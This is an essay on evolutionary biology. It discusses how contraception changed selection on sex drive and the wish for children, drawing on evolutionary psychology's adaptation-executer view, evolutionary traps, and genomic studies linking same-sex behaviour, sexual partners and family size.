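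An unselected inclination can still change, and selection can act on it later. The inclination rose while selection could not act on contraceptive use, and began to fall as soon as selection could.

Selection on the new behaviour could also alter the old disposition. If the genetic covariance is still 0.05 and sex drive no longer directly affects the number of children, average sex drive would fall by about 0.009 SD per generation (0.05 × 0.1875). This is much slower than the earlier rise of 0.06 SD.

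The example's least realistic assumption may be that the genetic covariance stays the same when contraceptives arrive. *G* describes a population in a particular environment. *Environmental effects on genetic variance are likely to constrain adaptation* (2024) explains that both genetic variances and covariances can change with the environment if genotypes respond to it differently. A covariance measured in a modern population would therefore be an uncertain guide to what happened before contraception.

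### Reaction norms

A reaction norm describes how one genotype responds across a range of environments. *Novel Perspective of Hormesis in Evolution* explains that biologists draw it as a graph with the environment on the horizontal axis and the trait on the vertical axis. For example, two women with different genotypes might each have five children, on average, in a society without contraceptives, but in a society with contraceptives one would have three and the other would have one. Their reaction norms differ only in the second society. As long as everybody lives in the first, this difference never appears, so selection cannot act on it.

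Biologists used to disagree about whether selection acts on reaction norms or separately on the trait in each environment. Those who took the second view would treat family size without contraceptives and family size with contraceptives as two traits. In Lande's equation, the selection gradient for family size with contraceptives is zero until somebody lives in a society that has them, so until then this trait can change only through its genetic covariance with the other. According to *Estimating (Non)Linear Selection on Reaction Norms* (2025), theorists have since shown that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent.

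We can describe what our ancestors inherited as one broad disposition or as a long list of responses to particular circumstances. Either way, selection could not act directly on their responses to circumstances that none of them had encountered.

### Hidden variation

The difference between the two women is an example of hidden, or cryptic, genetic variation, which has no visible effect until the environment changes. A variant that affects a trait in one environment but not in another is called conditionally neutral. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* notes that such variants can become fairly common by chance while they have no effect, because selection does not remove them. When the environment changes, selection may suddenly have many genetic differences to act on.

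In *Increased adaptive potential in novel environments can be predicted from genetic variance*, Walter, Monro and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden variation in two species of daisy on Mount Etna. One grows on disturbed ground such as roadsides, mostly on the lower slopes, and the other grows on lava flows above 2,000 metres. The researchers crossed plants of each species to produce about 200 families. They glued 19,232 seeds to toothpicks, planted seeds from every family at 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 metres, and recorded which seedlings survived the summer.

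Each father had offspring by up to three mothers, so the researchers could estimate the genetic variance in survival by comparing the survival of different fathers' offspring. At the elevations where each species normally grows, this variance was close to zero, so genetic differences between seedlings hardly affected their chance of surviving. When the researchers planted the low-elevation species at 2,000 metres and the high-elevation species at 500 metres, fewer seedlings survived and the genetic variance was higher, meaning that some families survived much better than others.

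But the time seedlings took to grow ten leaves showed the opposite pattern, with substantial genetic variance within each species' normal range and almost none in the new environment. A new environment can therefore hide genetic differences as well as reveal them.

In both species, the families that developed faster at home also tended to survive better in the new environment. This suggests that selection at home could change how well a species survives somewhere it has never grown, even though selection never acted on its survival there. At 500 metres, where the low-elevation species lives, seedlings that developed faster were more likely to survive, so selection there could also make the species better at surviving at 2,000 metres. At 2,000 metres, where the high-elevation species lives, slower development was an advantage, so selection there could make that species worse at surviving at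 500 metres. The estimates of these genetic correlations are imprecise, though, and the researchers followed the seedlings for less than a year and did not count their offspring.

Laboratory studies have also found hidden variation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (2026) describes Rutherford and Lindquist's work on fruit flies and Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins keep their shape. Hsp90 normally masks the effects of many genetic differences. Under stress it no longer does so, and flies that would otherwise have looked much the same develop a variety of forms. Hidden variation can also speed up adaptation. *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* reports an experiment by Hayden and colleagues on populations of RNA molecules that act as enzymes. Populations with a lot of hidden variation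 adapted to a new chemical environment six times faster than populations with little.

New environments do not always reveal hidden genetic variation. Riley, Oostra and Plaistow (2023), in *Does the definition of a novel environment affect the ability to detect cryptic genetic variation?*, describe the support for this idea as mixed. *Natural selection mediated by seasonal time constraints increases the alignment between evolvability* reports no general increase in genetic variance when northern populations grew up with southern day lengths and southern populations with northern ones, though neither had experienced the other's day lengths for thousands of generations. Walter and colleagues suspect that new environments are more likely to reveal genetic differences in survival and other direct components of fitness than in growth or form. Human family size is a direct component of fitness,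 so if they are right, we might expect new environments to reveal hidden variation in it.

The variation may also be unhelpful for another reason. *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?* argues that variants whose effects selection has never acted on should change a trait in random directions, including harmful ones. This argument applies best to variants that had no effect in the old environment. The genes that influence contraceptive use probably affected other things long before the pill, and selection could have acted on those effects.

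Forgetfulness is a possible example. In an ancestral population, a forgetful person may have had some trouble finding food or keeping promises, but she would not have had more children through missing a contraceptive pill, as she might today. If heritable differences in forgetfulness now affect family size in this way, selection favours forgetfulness through a route that did not exist before 1960.

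## Organisms as executors of adaptations, not maximisers of fitness

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, call organisms adaptation-executers, meaning that past selection built the mechanisms in their minds and those mechanisms now respond to their surroundings. For example, when a woman decides whether to take a contraceptive pill, her decision comes from such mechanisms. Selection changes populations over many generations, so it cannot adjust her response to the situation at the moment she chooses.

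Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Susan, who salts her eggs. A researcher who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers might ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it suited our ancestors' need for salt and their chances of finding any. An explanation of this kind could be correct even if the salt is bad for Susan. They think that people have goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but that maximising fitness is not among them.

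One mechanism can produce many different behaviours. Sexual jealousy, an example from the psychologist David Buss, can lead one man to threaten his rival, another to complain to his partner, and a third to look for someone more faithful. It is hard to predict which of these a man will do, or which would leave him with the most descendants, but fairly safe to predict that he will feel jealous. This is why Cosmides and Tooby claim that selection cannot favour behaviour as such, only mechanisms that produce it.

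### How cues guide behaviour

A mechanism can respond only to what an organism can detect. For example, people can't see an ambush in the dark, but they can tell that night has fallen, and a fear of travelling alone at night protects them from both ambushes and predators. Nightfall is a cue, meaning something detectable that used to go together with something that mattered for reproduction.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) use incest as an example in *The Past Explains the Present*. Close relatives who have children together risk passing on two copies of the same harmful gene variant. People cannot see genetic relatedness, but in ancestral conditions the children they grew up with were often their brothers and sisters. A mechanism that reduced sexual interest between people who had spent their early years together would have prevented much incest, even if nobody understood why it was harmful.

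Tooby and Cosmides report that unrelated boys and girls who grew up together in small groups in Israeli kibbutzim later showed little sexual interest in each other, although they would have been suitable partners. Researchers still argue about how strong this effect was. If it arose because an evolved mechanism uses growing up together as a cue of kinship, the mechanism was working as it always had, but the cue was no longer reliable. A researcher who assumed that people maximise fitness would have to look for some hidden benefit of avoiding childhood companions, such as strangers being easier to deceive.

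Even in ancestral conditions, cues were sometimes wrong. Cosmides and Tooby (1995), in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior*, point out that a trait need only be beneficial on balance across the situations that organisms used to meet. Suppose that a cue triggers some behaviour, and that the cue is right on a proportion *q* of occasions. The behaviour increases fitness on average if

*q × gain > (1 − q) × cost*

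As a hypothetical example, if an insect that responds to a cue gains ten offspring when the cue is right and loses one when it is wrong, responding increases its expected number of offspring as long as the cue is right more than one time in eleven. Selection can therefore favour a mechanism that makes mistakes most of the time.

### Ancestral environments and mismatch

The psychiatrist John Bowlby introduced the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" in 1969, while trying to explain why young children become so attached to their mothers. Tooby and Cosmides define it as a statistical composite of the past conditions that affected a given adaptation, with more weight given to those that were common or had large effects on reproduction. For example, the ancestral environment of the eye includes the properties of light, and that of incest avoidance includes who grew up with whom. The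 composite can include any amount of variation, such as a predator being more dangerous under a full moon, though some critics later took the term to mean a particular place or a past in which nothing changed.

Symons calls an environment "evolutionarily novel" for a species if at least one of the features to which the species is adapted now lies outside that feature's long-term range of variation. The other features may be unchanged. Modern cities, for example, are novel for humans in many ways but have the same gravity as ancestral environments.

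Mismatch occurs when an adaptation no longer has its old effect on reproduction because conditions have changed. A novel environment does not always cause it. Our ancestors never met a truck, yet people see trucks coming and get out of the way, because a truck is a large object approaching fast and our ancestors met plenty of those. Tooby and Cosmides argue that, in general, mechanisms can cope with a new situation only if it contains cues that were also present in old ones.

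### Beetles, bottles and beach lights

In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles (*Julodimorpha bakewelli*) in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Females are large, shiny and brown, with small dimples on their wing covers. The bottles were also shiny and brown, with rows of small glass bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz laid four bottles on open ground. Within half an hour two had attracted beetles, and a total of six males mounted the bottles. The males did not leave until the researchers removed them, and ants attacked one while he was trying to mate. A wine bottle of a different brown, without the bumps, attracted none.

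The experiment was small and did not vary colour and texture separately, so it does not show which cue mattered more. But it shows that the males did not need to recognise a female as such, because before there were bottles, responding to a few of her visible features was enough to find one.

Newly hatched sea turtles usually come out of the sand at night and have to reach the water quickly. On a natural beach, the sky over the sea is brighter than the dunes and plants behind the nest. When Michael Salmon and colleagues tested hatchlings in a laboratory arena in 1992, the turtles crawled towards brighter parts of the horizon and away from tall, dark shapes. Near a lit road or hotel, the same responses can lead them inland, where many die of exhaustion or dehydration or are killed by predators.

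The ecologists Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman (2002) called cases like these evolutionary traps. A trap forms when a sudden environmental change makes a formerly reliable cue lead an animal to a bad choice, even though a better one is available. Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih (2013) explained that the bad option may have become more attractive, a once-good option may have become worse, or both. A trap is severe if the animal prefers the worse option, and less severe if it cannot tell the two apart.

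The earlier inequality helps to explain why traps can suddenly become serious. If a male beetle loses one offspring when he mounts the wrong object and gains ten when he mounts a female, he benefits from mounting almost anything that looks vaguely female. But if he stays on a bottle until he dies, he loses all his future matings. If those would have produced 40 offspring, he benefits on average only when the cue is right more than 80 per cent of the time.

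Some animals can learn to avoid a trap, but a turtle hatchling cannot, because it makes the journey only once. Selection can also remove the trap if animals inherit different responses to the cue and enough of them survive, though a small population may die out first. People can remove the trap for turtles by turning off the lights.

Contraception resembles these traps in that it makes sexual desire less likely to lead to offspring. But the beetle responds to the bottle as it would to a female, whereas a couple using contraception usually know that they are preventing pregnancy. Their behaviour is therefore evidence about what people want when they have correct information. Pornography is closer to the bottle, since it presents some of the visual cues of a partner without the partner.

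### The dispute over counting children

In 1990 the journal *Ethology and Sociobiology* published several articles on whether researchers can learn about evolved psychology by measuring how many children people have. Turke, whom Symons was criticising, thought they could. In his view, people's ability to imagine possible futures evolved to help them deal with new social conditions, so they often behave in ways that increase their fitness even in a changed environment. Researchers could then find out which cues people respond to by recording where they behave this way and where they don't.

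Prosperous people in industrial countries often have fewer children than poorer people. Turke and the anthropologist Patricia Draper suggested that women judge whether they can support a child partly by how many relatives live close enough to help. A well-paid woman who lives far from her family may therefore feel poorer than a woman with little money who lives among her relatives. Tooby and Cosmides, who disagreed with Turke on much else, called this hypothesis promising. Researchers would probably not have arrived at it without looking at birth rates.

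The biologist Richard Alexander, who sided with Turke in the dispute, did not claim that people consciously try to reproduce as much as possible (Alexander 1990). They may seek reputation, for example, which may lead to power, then wealth, and then the resources for raising children. They may even vehemently deny that reproduction is their goal.

Symons thought that the number of children people have is a poor guide to how the mind works. People who avoid trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but this correlation doesn't help explain vision, which researchers need experiments to understand. Such correlations can also be misleading. If fever helps the body fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may have the fewest children because they were the most seriously ill. A comparison of only the living also leaves out the people the illness killed.

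The two sides also disagreed about research by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon on the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Chagnon found that men who had killed someone had more children, on average, than other men of similar age. Turke took this as evidence that Yanomamö men have an adaptation for seeking a reputation for fierceness when circumstances favour it. Symons replied that many kinds of psychology could produce the same correlation, such as a general tendency to imitate successful people or a desire for whatever one's culture respects. Without a specific hypothesis about the mechanism, the correlation is not evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

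Symons preferred to study what people do in new circumstances, whether or not it increases their fitness. Among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, about half of the men and a third of the women smoked recently introduced tobacco or cannabis. Some walked for four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back to get enough to last 12 hours. Men who smoked heavily tended to have fewer possessions, and men with fewer possessions were less likely to obtain wives. Researchers need not find a reproductive benefit in smoking. The drugs' effects on the brain can help them understand mechanisms that evolved before the drugs reached the forest.

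Human population growth does not rule out maladaptive behaviour. Tooby and Cosmides acknowledge that the population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years. But better food production and medicine could account for all of this growth, even if many of our psychological mechanisms had no effect on reproduction or reduced it. A person's number of children depends on many mechanisms, so we cannot use it to tell whether any one of them is working as it used to.

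Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, later took up Turke's side of the argument. They agree with evolutionary psychologists that organisms have no general mechanism for maximising fitness, and say that most behavioural ecologists agree too. But they object that evolutionary psychologists often claim a mismatch without measuring reproduction. A popular essay, Read the Sequences' *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, contains an example of this kind of reasoning, in which a taste for sugar leads people to eat chocolate, which makes them fat, so they have fewer dates and fewer children. This may be true, but confirming the last step would require data on how many children people have.

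Stulp and colleagues describe a Swedish study by Goodman and colleagues with data covering several generations. It found that people who limited their fertility had fewer descendants, and so lower fitness, in the long run, even though the descendants of larger families tended to have lower status and less education.

Symons is right about the design of the mind, since varying the cues is a much better way to discover which ones produce sexual desire than counting children. But mismatch is a claim about reproduction, and Symons relies on birth rates when he remarks that people in industrial societies reproduce far below their potential. Without data on births, we could know that people who use contraception still want sex, but not that their sex drive has less effect on reproduction than it once did.

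### Do people build environments that suit their genes?

Humans change their environment far more than most animals do, which may reduce mismatch. Biologists call it niche construction when organisms modify their surroundings through their activities and choices. Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, use this idea to dispute the view that modern humans' adaptations lag unusually far behind their environment. They argue that people construct a world that largely suits them, and often use culture to compensate when their genes have not caught up. For example, heated houses and warm clothes allow people whose bodies cope badly with cold to live through northern winters.

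Niche construction, in which people change their environment to suit themselves, can protect an old adaptation from mismatch, so we shouldn't assume that every new feature of modern life causes one. But it can also cause mismatch, because what suits people need not increase their fitness. We build heated houses because we like to be warm, and being warm usually helps us survive. We make saccharin because we like sweetness, but saccharin contains none of the energy that sweetness used to indicate. Tooby and Cosmides argue that as technology improves, people become better at producing the cues they enjoy without the benefits that used to come with them. Contraception is another invention that suits people without necessarily increasing their fitness.

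### Treating organisms as if they had goals

Biologists often make good predictions by assuming that organisms try to maximise fitness, even if they don't. For example, according to the marginal value theorem, a bird feeding in one bush should fly to another when its rate of finding food falls to the average rate for the area, including the time spent travelling between bushes. Biologists can test this prediction on real birds without knowing how a bird decides when to leave.

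In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen called the assumption behind such research the phenotypic gambit. The researcher treats each possible strategy as if it had its own gene variant, so that the strategy with the highest fitness could spread. Stulp and colleagues describe the gambit as assuming that there are few or no constraints, genetic or otherwise, on reaching the solution that maximises fitness. This is a gamble because real inheritance is more complicated, and the best strategy may never have been available to selection.

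Assuming that an organism will act to maximise its fitness is more reasonable for a bird in the kind of woodland where its ancestors lived than for a person with contraceptives. Even when this assumption correctly predicts behaviour, we still need to find the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Tooby and Cosmides note that a forager needs some way to estimate the average rate of finding food, which raises the question of how it gets that information.

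The philosopher Samir Okasha examines this way of thinking in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He distinguishes between treating an organism as if it were an agent with a goal and treating natural selection as an agent that chooses between organisms. He argues that the first makes sense only if the organism's traits have evolved to work towards a single overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose.

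An organism's genes do not always meet this condition. Cosmides and Tooby point out that different genes in the same individual may spread best under different circumstances. For example, mitochondria are parts of the cell that have their own DNA, and children inherit this DNA from their mothers. A mutation in it could therefore spread by helping daughters, even if it harmed sons.

Most human genes spread through sons and daughters alike, but treating people as maximisers of fitness can still mislead when their environment changes. Sexual desire, love of children and the desire for status may once have contributed to reproduction together. Now people can satisfy sexual desire without having children, and pursue status instead of having them. People once behaved more as if their single goal was to leave descendants, but they could have done so without anyone ever having that goal in mind.

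### What would a real fitness-maximiser do?

A man who wanted only to spread his genes would be delighted by the invention of sperm banks. A child conceived from his donated sperm is as closely related to him as a child he has with his wife, and other people will pay to raise it. If he had two children at home and 20 through donation, a few medical appointments would have multiplied his number of children by 11.

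A man whose goal was to have as many descendants as possible would donate sperm as often as the rules allowed, and campaign for looser rules. He would offer to pay the clinic. He would use contraception only when a birth now would lead to fewer descendants later. A woman with the same goal would have fewer opportunities, because egg donation requires drugs and a medical procedure, but she would still take more interest in it than most women do. If most people had this goal, clinics would have long waiting lists of donors. In reality, clinics advertise for donors and most healthy men never apply.

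This thought experiment has limits. Clinics reject many applicants, many countries restrict how many families can use one donor, and some men may worry that a child will one day want to meet them. But these obstacles would matter much less to someone who wanted only descendants, and they do not explain why so few people resent the obstacles themselves. A few enthusiastic donors may want descendants for their own sake, but the question is what people generally want.

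The sperm bank example is evidence against a general desire to spread one's genes, but it is weaker evidence against a desire to raise children. A donor's child lives with someone else, so a man who strongly wants to raise children might have no interest in donating.

Large families provide a test without this complication. Tooby and Cosmides cite the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose families averaged more than ten children. Their reproductive success attracted little interest, and hardly anyone imitated them. Symons adds that ignorance cannot explain this, since everyone knows of couples with ordinary incomes and many children. Most people want fewer children, which is hard to reconcile with a desire for as many descendants as possible.

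### Why selection did not produce a desire to maximise fitness

Someone who had this desire and could act on it well would leave more descendants today than most of us. Why did selection not produce that desire?

Organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness partly because they cannot observe fitness in time to guide their choices. A person deciding whether to marry, move or eat something will not know for decades how the choice affects the number of her descendants, so she has to rely on things she can detect now. Tooby and Cosmides argue that planning does not remove this need, because a planner also needs goals and ways of recognising when she has reached them.

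They also claim that an all-purpose fitness-maximiser is impossible in principle. It would have to work in every possible environment, and every cue has the opposite meaning in some of them, so it could not rely on any particular cue. Growing up together, for example, indicates kinship in one society but could indicate its absence in another. Without cues, the maximiser could only choose at random. Symons compares it to a chess program that contains only the rule "win".

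This argument is strong against a mechanism that always finds the best action, but much weaker against merely having the goal. A chess program needs more than the rule "win", but it can have that goal along with methods for choosing moves. Likewise, a person could want as many descendants as possible and use ordinary knowledge to pursue this, however imperfectly. The man at the sperm bank is easy to imagine, so Tooby and Cosmides seem to overstate the case when they say that such a goal is probably impossible to build into any computational system.

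Organisms probably don't calculate fitness because doing so would have been slow and error-prone. Hunger prompts people to eat without estimating how a meal will affect their number of grandchildren. Such effects would also be extremely difficult to estimate. Suppose a habit adds an average of 0.01 children over a lifetime, and the standard deviation in people's number of children is 2. To notice the benefit by watching others, someone would have to compare about 320,000 people with the habit to 320,000 without it, and even then the difference would be only twice its standard error.

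Selection can act on such a small advantage without anyone noticing it. Suppose that everyone else averages 2 children and that offspring inherit the habit from a single parent, as in asexual organisms. In a population large enough for luck to even out, a habit that begins with 1 per cent of the population would reach about 60 per cent after 1,000 generations. People who inherited a liking for the habit would do better than people who tried to work out its value and often got it wrong.

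Finally, the necessary variants may never have arisen. To want descendants as such, a person needs the idea of a descendant and some understanding of how sex leads to one. An inherited change would then have to attach a strong motive to that idea. Even if such a change occurred, to spread it would have to improve on the motives people already had. If people who wanted sex and loved their babies already had about as many children as they could raise, a desire for descendants would have added little.

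This last explanation is plausible but difficult to test, because nobody knows which variants our ancestors had. It also does not rule out baby fever, since wanting a baby requires much less abstract thought than wanting to maximise one's fitness, and people can tell whether they have a baby.

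## Sex drive before and after contraception

Wright's answer to the contraception puzzle is that people loved sex and then loved the babies it produced. This inaccurately suggests that sex drive alone largely determined how many children our ancestors had, and that people had little control over family size until recently.

### Small families before modern contraception

A woman who nurses a baby day and night is less likely to ovulate, so she may not conceive for a long time after each birth, however often she has sex. The anthropologists Melvin Konner and Carol Worthman reported in 1980 that !Kung mothers in the Kalahari nursed several times an hour and had children about 44 months apart. Many West African societies expected couples to abstain from sex while the mother was nursing.

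Long gaps between births weaken the effect of sex drive on family size. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman has 20 fertile years, each pregnancy lasts nine months, and nursing prevents conception for 24 months after each birth. If she has a 10 per cent chance of conceiving in each remaining month, she waits ten months on average, so her births are 43 months apart and she has about 5.6 children. If she and her husband want sex so much more that the monthly chance doubles to 20 per cent, the average wait falls to five months and she has about 6.3 children, an increase of only 13 per cent.

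So among couples who already had sex regularly, selection for a stronger sex drive may have been fairly weak. Sex drive could have mattered more for whether a person found a partner at all or, for a man, how many women he had children with.

Parents also limited their families after conception. David Lancy's *The Anthropology of Childhood* describes customs in many villages that required or quietly permitted abortion and infanticide, alongside others that protected pregnant women and newborns. Lancy reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children. Ache fathers provided much of the food, and mothers had to watch small children constantly in a dangerous forest. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family and left any others in the jungle. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, women often had several brief affairs before settling into marriage,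 and often buried babies from these affairs immediately after birth. The anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy recorded 141 Ayoreo births, of which 54 ended in infanticide.

A newborn soon dies without care, so parents did not need to kill it deliberately. According to the research Lancy draws on, families deciding whether to keep a healthy baby most often considered whether they had enough resources. Foragers who often moved camp were more willing to commit infanticide if they would otherwise have had to carry two small children. Farmers, whose children could work from a young age, generally had larger families than neighbouring foragers, especially where relatives helped with childcare.

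This evidence shows that sex drive was not enough, because somebody also had to be willing to keep the baby. It also shows that people weighed children against other things long before the pill. Some critics of the standard account go further and argue that today's small families result from the same flexible psychology responding to new circumstances.

But infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception. A woman who abandoned a newborn had already gone through the dangers of pregnancy and birth, and could have spent those months nursing an older child. Until recently, most couples could not have sex regularly for decades and expect only one or two pregnancies. Withdrawal and abstinence could reduce the number of pregnancies, but withdrawal is unreliable and abstinence means giving up sex.

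Limiting births may also have increased the number of children who survived. Suppose one forager has nine children close together and raises a third of them, while another has six further apart and raises two thirds. The first has three surviving children and the second has four. If limiting births usually worked like this, it helped people reproduce. Prosperous parents who stop at two today rarely do so because a third child would endanger the others, and the Swedish data that Stulp and colleagues describe suggest that such parents have fewer descendants in the long run.

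The ethnographic figures are also limited because they come from small societies in recent centuries, which differed greatly from one another and were sometimes under pressure from settlers and missionaries. The Ache killed or abandoned a fifth of their children, but we cannot assume that ancestral foragers did so at the same rate. For the argument about sex drive, it is enough that parents in many societies without modern contraception decided which children to raise.

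### Wanting sex, wanting children and caring for them

Three dispositions contribute to reproduction: wanting sex, wanting children, and caring for a child once it is born. A person can have any one of them without the others. Many couples want sex but not children. A woman who cannot conceive may long for a baby, and a man who never planned to be a father may be devoted to his daughter within a week of her birth.

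These dispositions affect reproduction at different stages:

*surviving children = conceptions × share of conceptions that parents choose to raise × share of those that survive*

In a population without contraceptives, wanting sex mainly affects the number of conceptions. Wanting children mainly affects which pregnancies and babies parents keep, although it can also lead a couple to wean a baby early or resume sex sooner. Caring for children affects how many survive. Once contraceptives are available, wanting children also determines the number of conceptions, so it matters much more.

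Caplan called the wish for a child "baby fever", and researchers have tried to find out whether the term describes a real experience. The Finnish sociologist Anna Rotkirch (2007) collected written accounts from women who had experienced *vauvakuume*, the Finnish word for baby fever. Many described a sudden and almost physical longing, sometimes when they had no plans for a child. The women chose to write in, so their accounts are good evidence that the longing exists, but not of how common it is.

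Gary Brase and Sandra Brase (2012) surveyed American students and a broader group of people recruited online. On average, women reported wanting a baby more often and more strongly than men did, but many men reported it too. The strength of the wish depended on how much people enjoyed contact with babies, how much the crying and dirty nappies put them off, and how they weighed a baby against money, education, career and social life. The participants all lived in one rich country and reported their own feelings, and the surveys did not establish whether those feelings led to births.

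Most people still want children. In a survey of Michigan adults that the psychologists Jennifer and Zachary Neal published in 2022, about 22 per cent neither had children nor wanted any. Most of the others had or wanted children, though some were undecided.

Brase and Brase asked whether the wish for a child is itself an adaptation. It could be an evolved signal that this is a good time to have a child, a by-product of the tenderness people feel towards babies in general, or something that people, especially women, learn from their culture. Their results did not settle the question. Contact with babies affected the wish, which fits the by-product explanation, but a signal about timing might also respond to such contact. Practical trade-offs also affected the wish, which fits the signal explanation, but anyone who can plan ahead would take them into account.

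The history of family limitation makes it more plausible that the wish for children is an adaptation. If parents decided whether to keep a newborn, those who wanted children more may have kept more of them. Selection could then have favoured the wish, provided it was heritable and the additional children survived. The wish would have made little difference to how many children a person had if babies had simply followed from sex. However, nobody has shown that ancestral people who wanted children more left more descendants because of it.

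### Did more partners mean more children?

The ideal test of whether contraception removed the reproductive advantage of a strong sex drive would compare how many children people with stronger and weaker drives had, before and after the pill became available. Nobody appears to have such data. Geneticists have studied a related measure, the number of sexual partners people have had, but mostly while investigating a different question.

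Gene variants that make same-sex sexual behaviour more likely have persisted even though people who have same-sex partners have fewer children on average. One possible explanation is antagonistic pleiotropy, in which the same variant increases reproduction in some people and reduces it in others. Zietsch, Sidari and colleagues (2021), in *Genomic evidence consistent with antagonistic pleiotropy may help explain the evolutionary maintenance*, tested whether these variants are associated with having more opposite-sex partners among people who have only had opposite-sex partners.

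They used genome-wide association studies, which check a very large number of variants across the genome for correlations with a trait. According to Scimex's *How did homosexuality evolve?*, one analysis compared people who had ever had a same-sex partner with people who had not, among 477,522 people in the UK and the US. Another covered the number of opposite-sex partners of 358,426 people who had only had opposite-sex partners. From two such analyses, researchers can estimate a genetic correlation:

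*r_g = C / √(V_A1 × V_A2)*

This is the genetic covariance *C* from Lande's equation, rescaled so that it runs from −1 to 1.

Fořt, Flegr and colleagues (2024), in *Fertility of Czech Gay and Straight Men, Women, and Their Relatives*, report several of the 2021 study's estimates:

| Variants that correlate with | Trait in heterosexual people | Genetic correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Male same-sex behaviour | Women's number of opposite-sex partners | 0.32 |
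| Female same-sex behaviour | Women's number of opposite-sex partners | 0.73 |
| Male same-sex behaviour | Women's number of children | 0.01 |
| Male same-sex behaviour | Men's number of children | 0.18 |
| Female same-sex behaviour | Men's number of children | 0.30 |

Women with more of the variants that correlate with male same-sex behaviour tended to have more partners but not more children. Men with more of either set of variants tended to have more children. Having more partners may therefore have been an advantage for men but not for women, perhaps because a woman can have only a limited number of pregnancies, however many partners she has.

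Each of these variants has a tiny effect, and many people who carry them never have a same-sex partner, so none is a "gay gene". *Mining the Gaps* (2026) suggests that the variants associated with ever having had a same-sex partner may affect willingness to take risks, or openness to experience, rather than sexual orientation. By contrast, the variants associated with a higher proportion of same-sex partners are also associated with less risky behaviour and fewer partners in total.

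The University of Michigan biologists Siliang Song and Jianzhi Zhang doubted that more partners would still lead to more children when people use contraception. In *Contraception, evolution and the genetic maintenance of same-sex sexual behavior* (2023), they examined data on more than 300,000 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a database of genetic and health information. They divided participants by the year in which they first had sex. The pill became available to married women in Britain in 1961 and to unmarried women in 1967. Among people who first had sex between 1950 and 1959, the genetic variants that correlate with same-sex behaviour had a positive genetic correlation with number of children. From the 1960s, the correlation was negative. The relationship between heterosexual people's number of partners and number of children also changed from positive to negative.

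We would expect this if contraception had removed the advantage of having more partners. Song and Zhang concluded that the mechanism had probably stopped working at least half a century ago, and that the variants would slowly become rarer unless something else maintained them. Meanwhile, the proportion of participants reporting same-sex behaviour has risen in recent decades, probably because society has become more accepting. A behaviour can therefore become more common while selection acts against variants that make it more likely.

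However, the group from the 1950s could use the pill for most of their fertile years. *Epidemic thresholds across sexual behavior groups in the UK Biobank* (2026) states that participants were between 40 and 69 when they joined, between 2006 and 2010, so the oldest were born in about 1937. They were in their early twenties at the end of the 1950s, and about 24 when married women gained access to the pill.

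The groups also differed in other ways. Everyone in the 1950s group had first had sex by their early twenties, while people of the same age who started later were in the 1960s group. People who started early may also have married early and had larger families. Other changes came in the 1960s along with the pill. Parliament legalised abortion in most of Britain in 1967, and more women went on to higher education and paid work. The change of sign is consistent with an effect of contraception, but this comparison cannot separate the pill's effect from those of other differences between the groups.

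The direction of causation is also unclear. Someone who marries at 21 and has four children has fewer opportunities to meet new partners than someone who stays single until 35. Marriage and children may therefore reduce the number of partners, rather than the number of partners affecting the number of children.

The data also have limitations. Participants reported their own numbers of partners, which people do not always remember accurately or admit. UK Biobank is not representative of the British population, and *Probing the genomic landscape of human sexuality* (2023) puts its participation rate below 6 per cent. Song and Zhang acknowledge that results from British people of European ancestry may not hold in other populations.

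Fořt and colleagues looked for a reproductive benefit by asking whether gay men's relatives had more children. In their online survey, mainly of Czechs, mothers of the 459 gay men had an average of 2.20 children, and mothers of the 7,312 straight men had 2.15. This difference was not significant after adjusting for age, religion and the size of the participants' home towns. The participants were about 42 on average, so many of their grandmothers would have had children before the pill. Paternal grandmothers of gay men did have slightly more children than those of straight men (2.95 against 2.80), but maternal grandmothers did not. The survey therefore offers little support for a large benefit to relatives, even before the pill, though it was a much less direct test than studying the variants.

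### Risk-taking and number of children

According to the University of Michigan's *Genetic variants underlying male bisexual behavior, risk-taking linked to more children*, the 2023 result led Song and Zhang to look for another explanation of why the variants had persisted. Song and Zhang (2024) analysed bisexual behaviour and exclusively same-sex behaviour separately because their genetic correlates differ. Variants linked to exclusively same-sex behaviour correlated with having fewer children, while those linked to male bisexual behaviour correlated with having more.

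Song and Zhang attributed this to risk-taking. Men's willingness to take risks had a positive genetic correlation with both bisexual behaviour and number of children. When they adjusted for risk-taking, the correlation between the other two disappeared. In Sober's terms, they propose selection for male risk-taking and selection of the variants' effect on bisexual behaviour.

In The Hill's *New study helps explain ‘Darwinian paradox’ of same-sex attraction*, Zhang suggested that taking more risks would lead some people to have more sexual partners, and so more children. This seems hard to reconcile with his earlier study with Song, which found that more partners no longer meant more children. Zhang suggested elsewhere that risk-taking includes unprotected sex, which would be a better explanation. A man who is careless about contraception might father more children than average even if he has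 few partners. In that case, contraception would have changed which aspect of risk-taking leads to more children, from having more partners to having unprotected sex.

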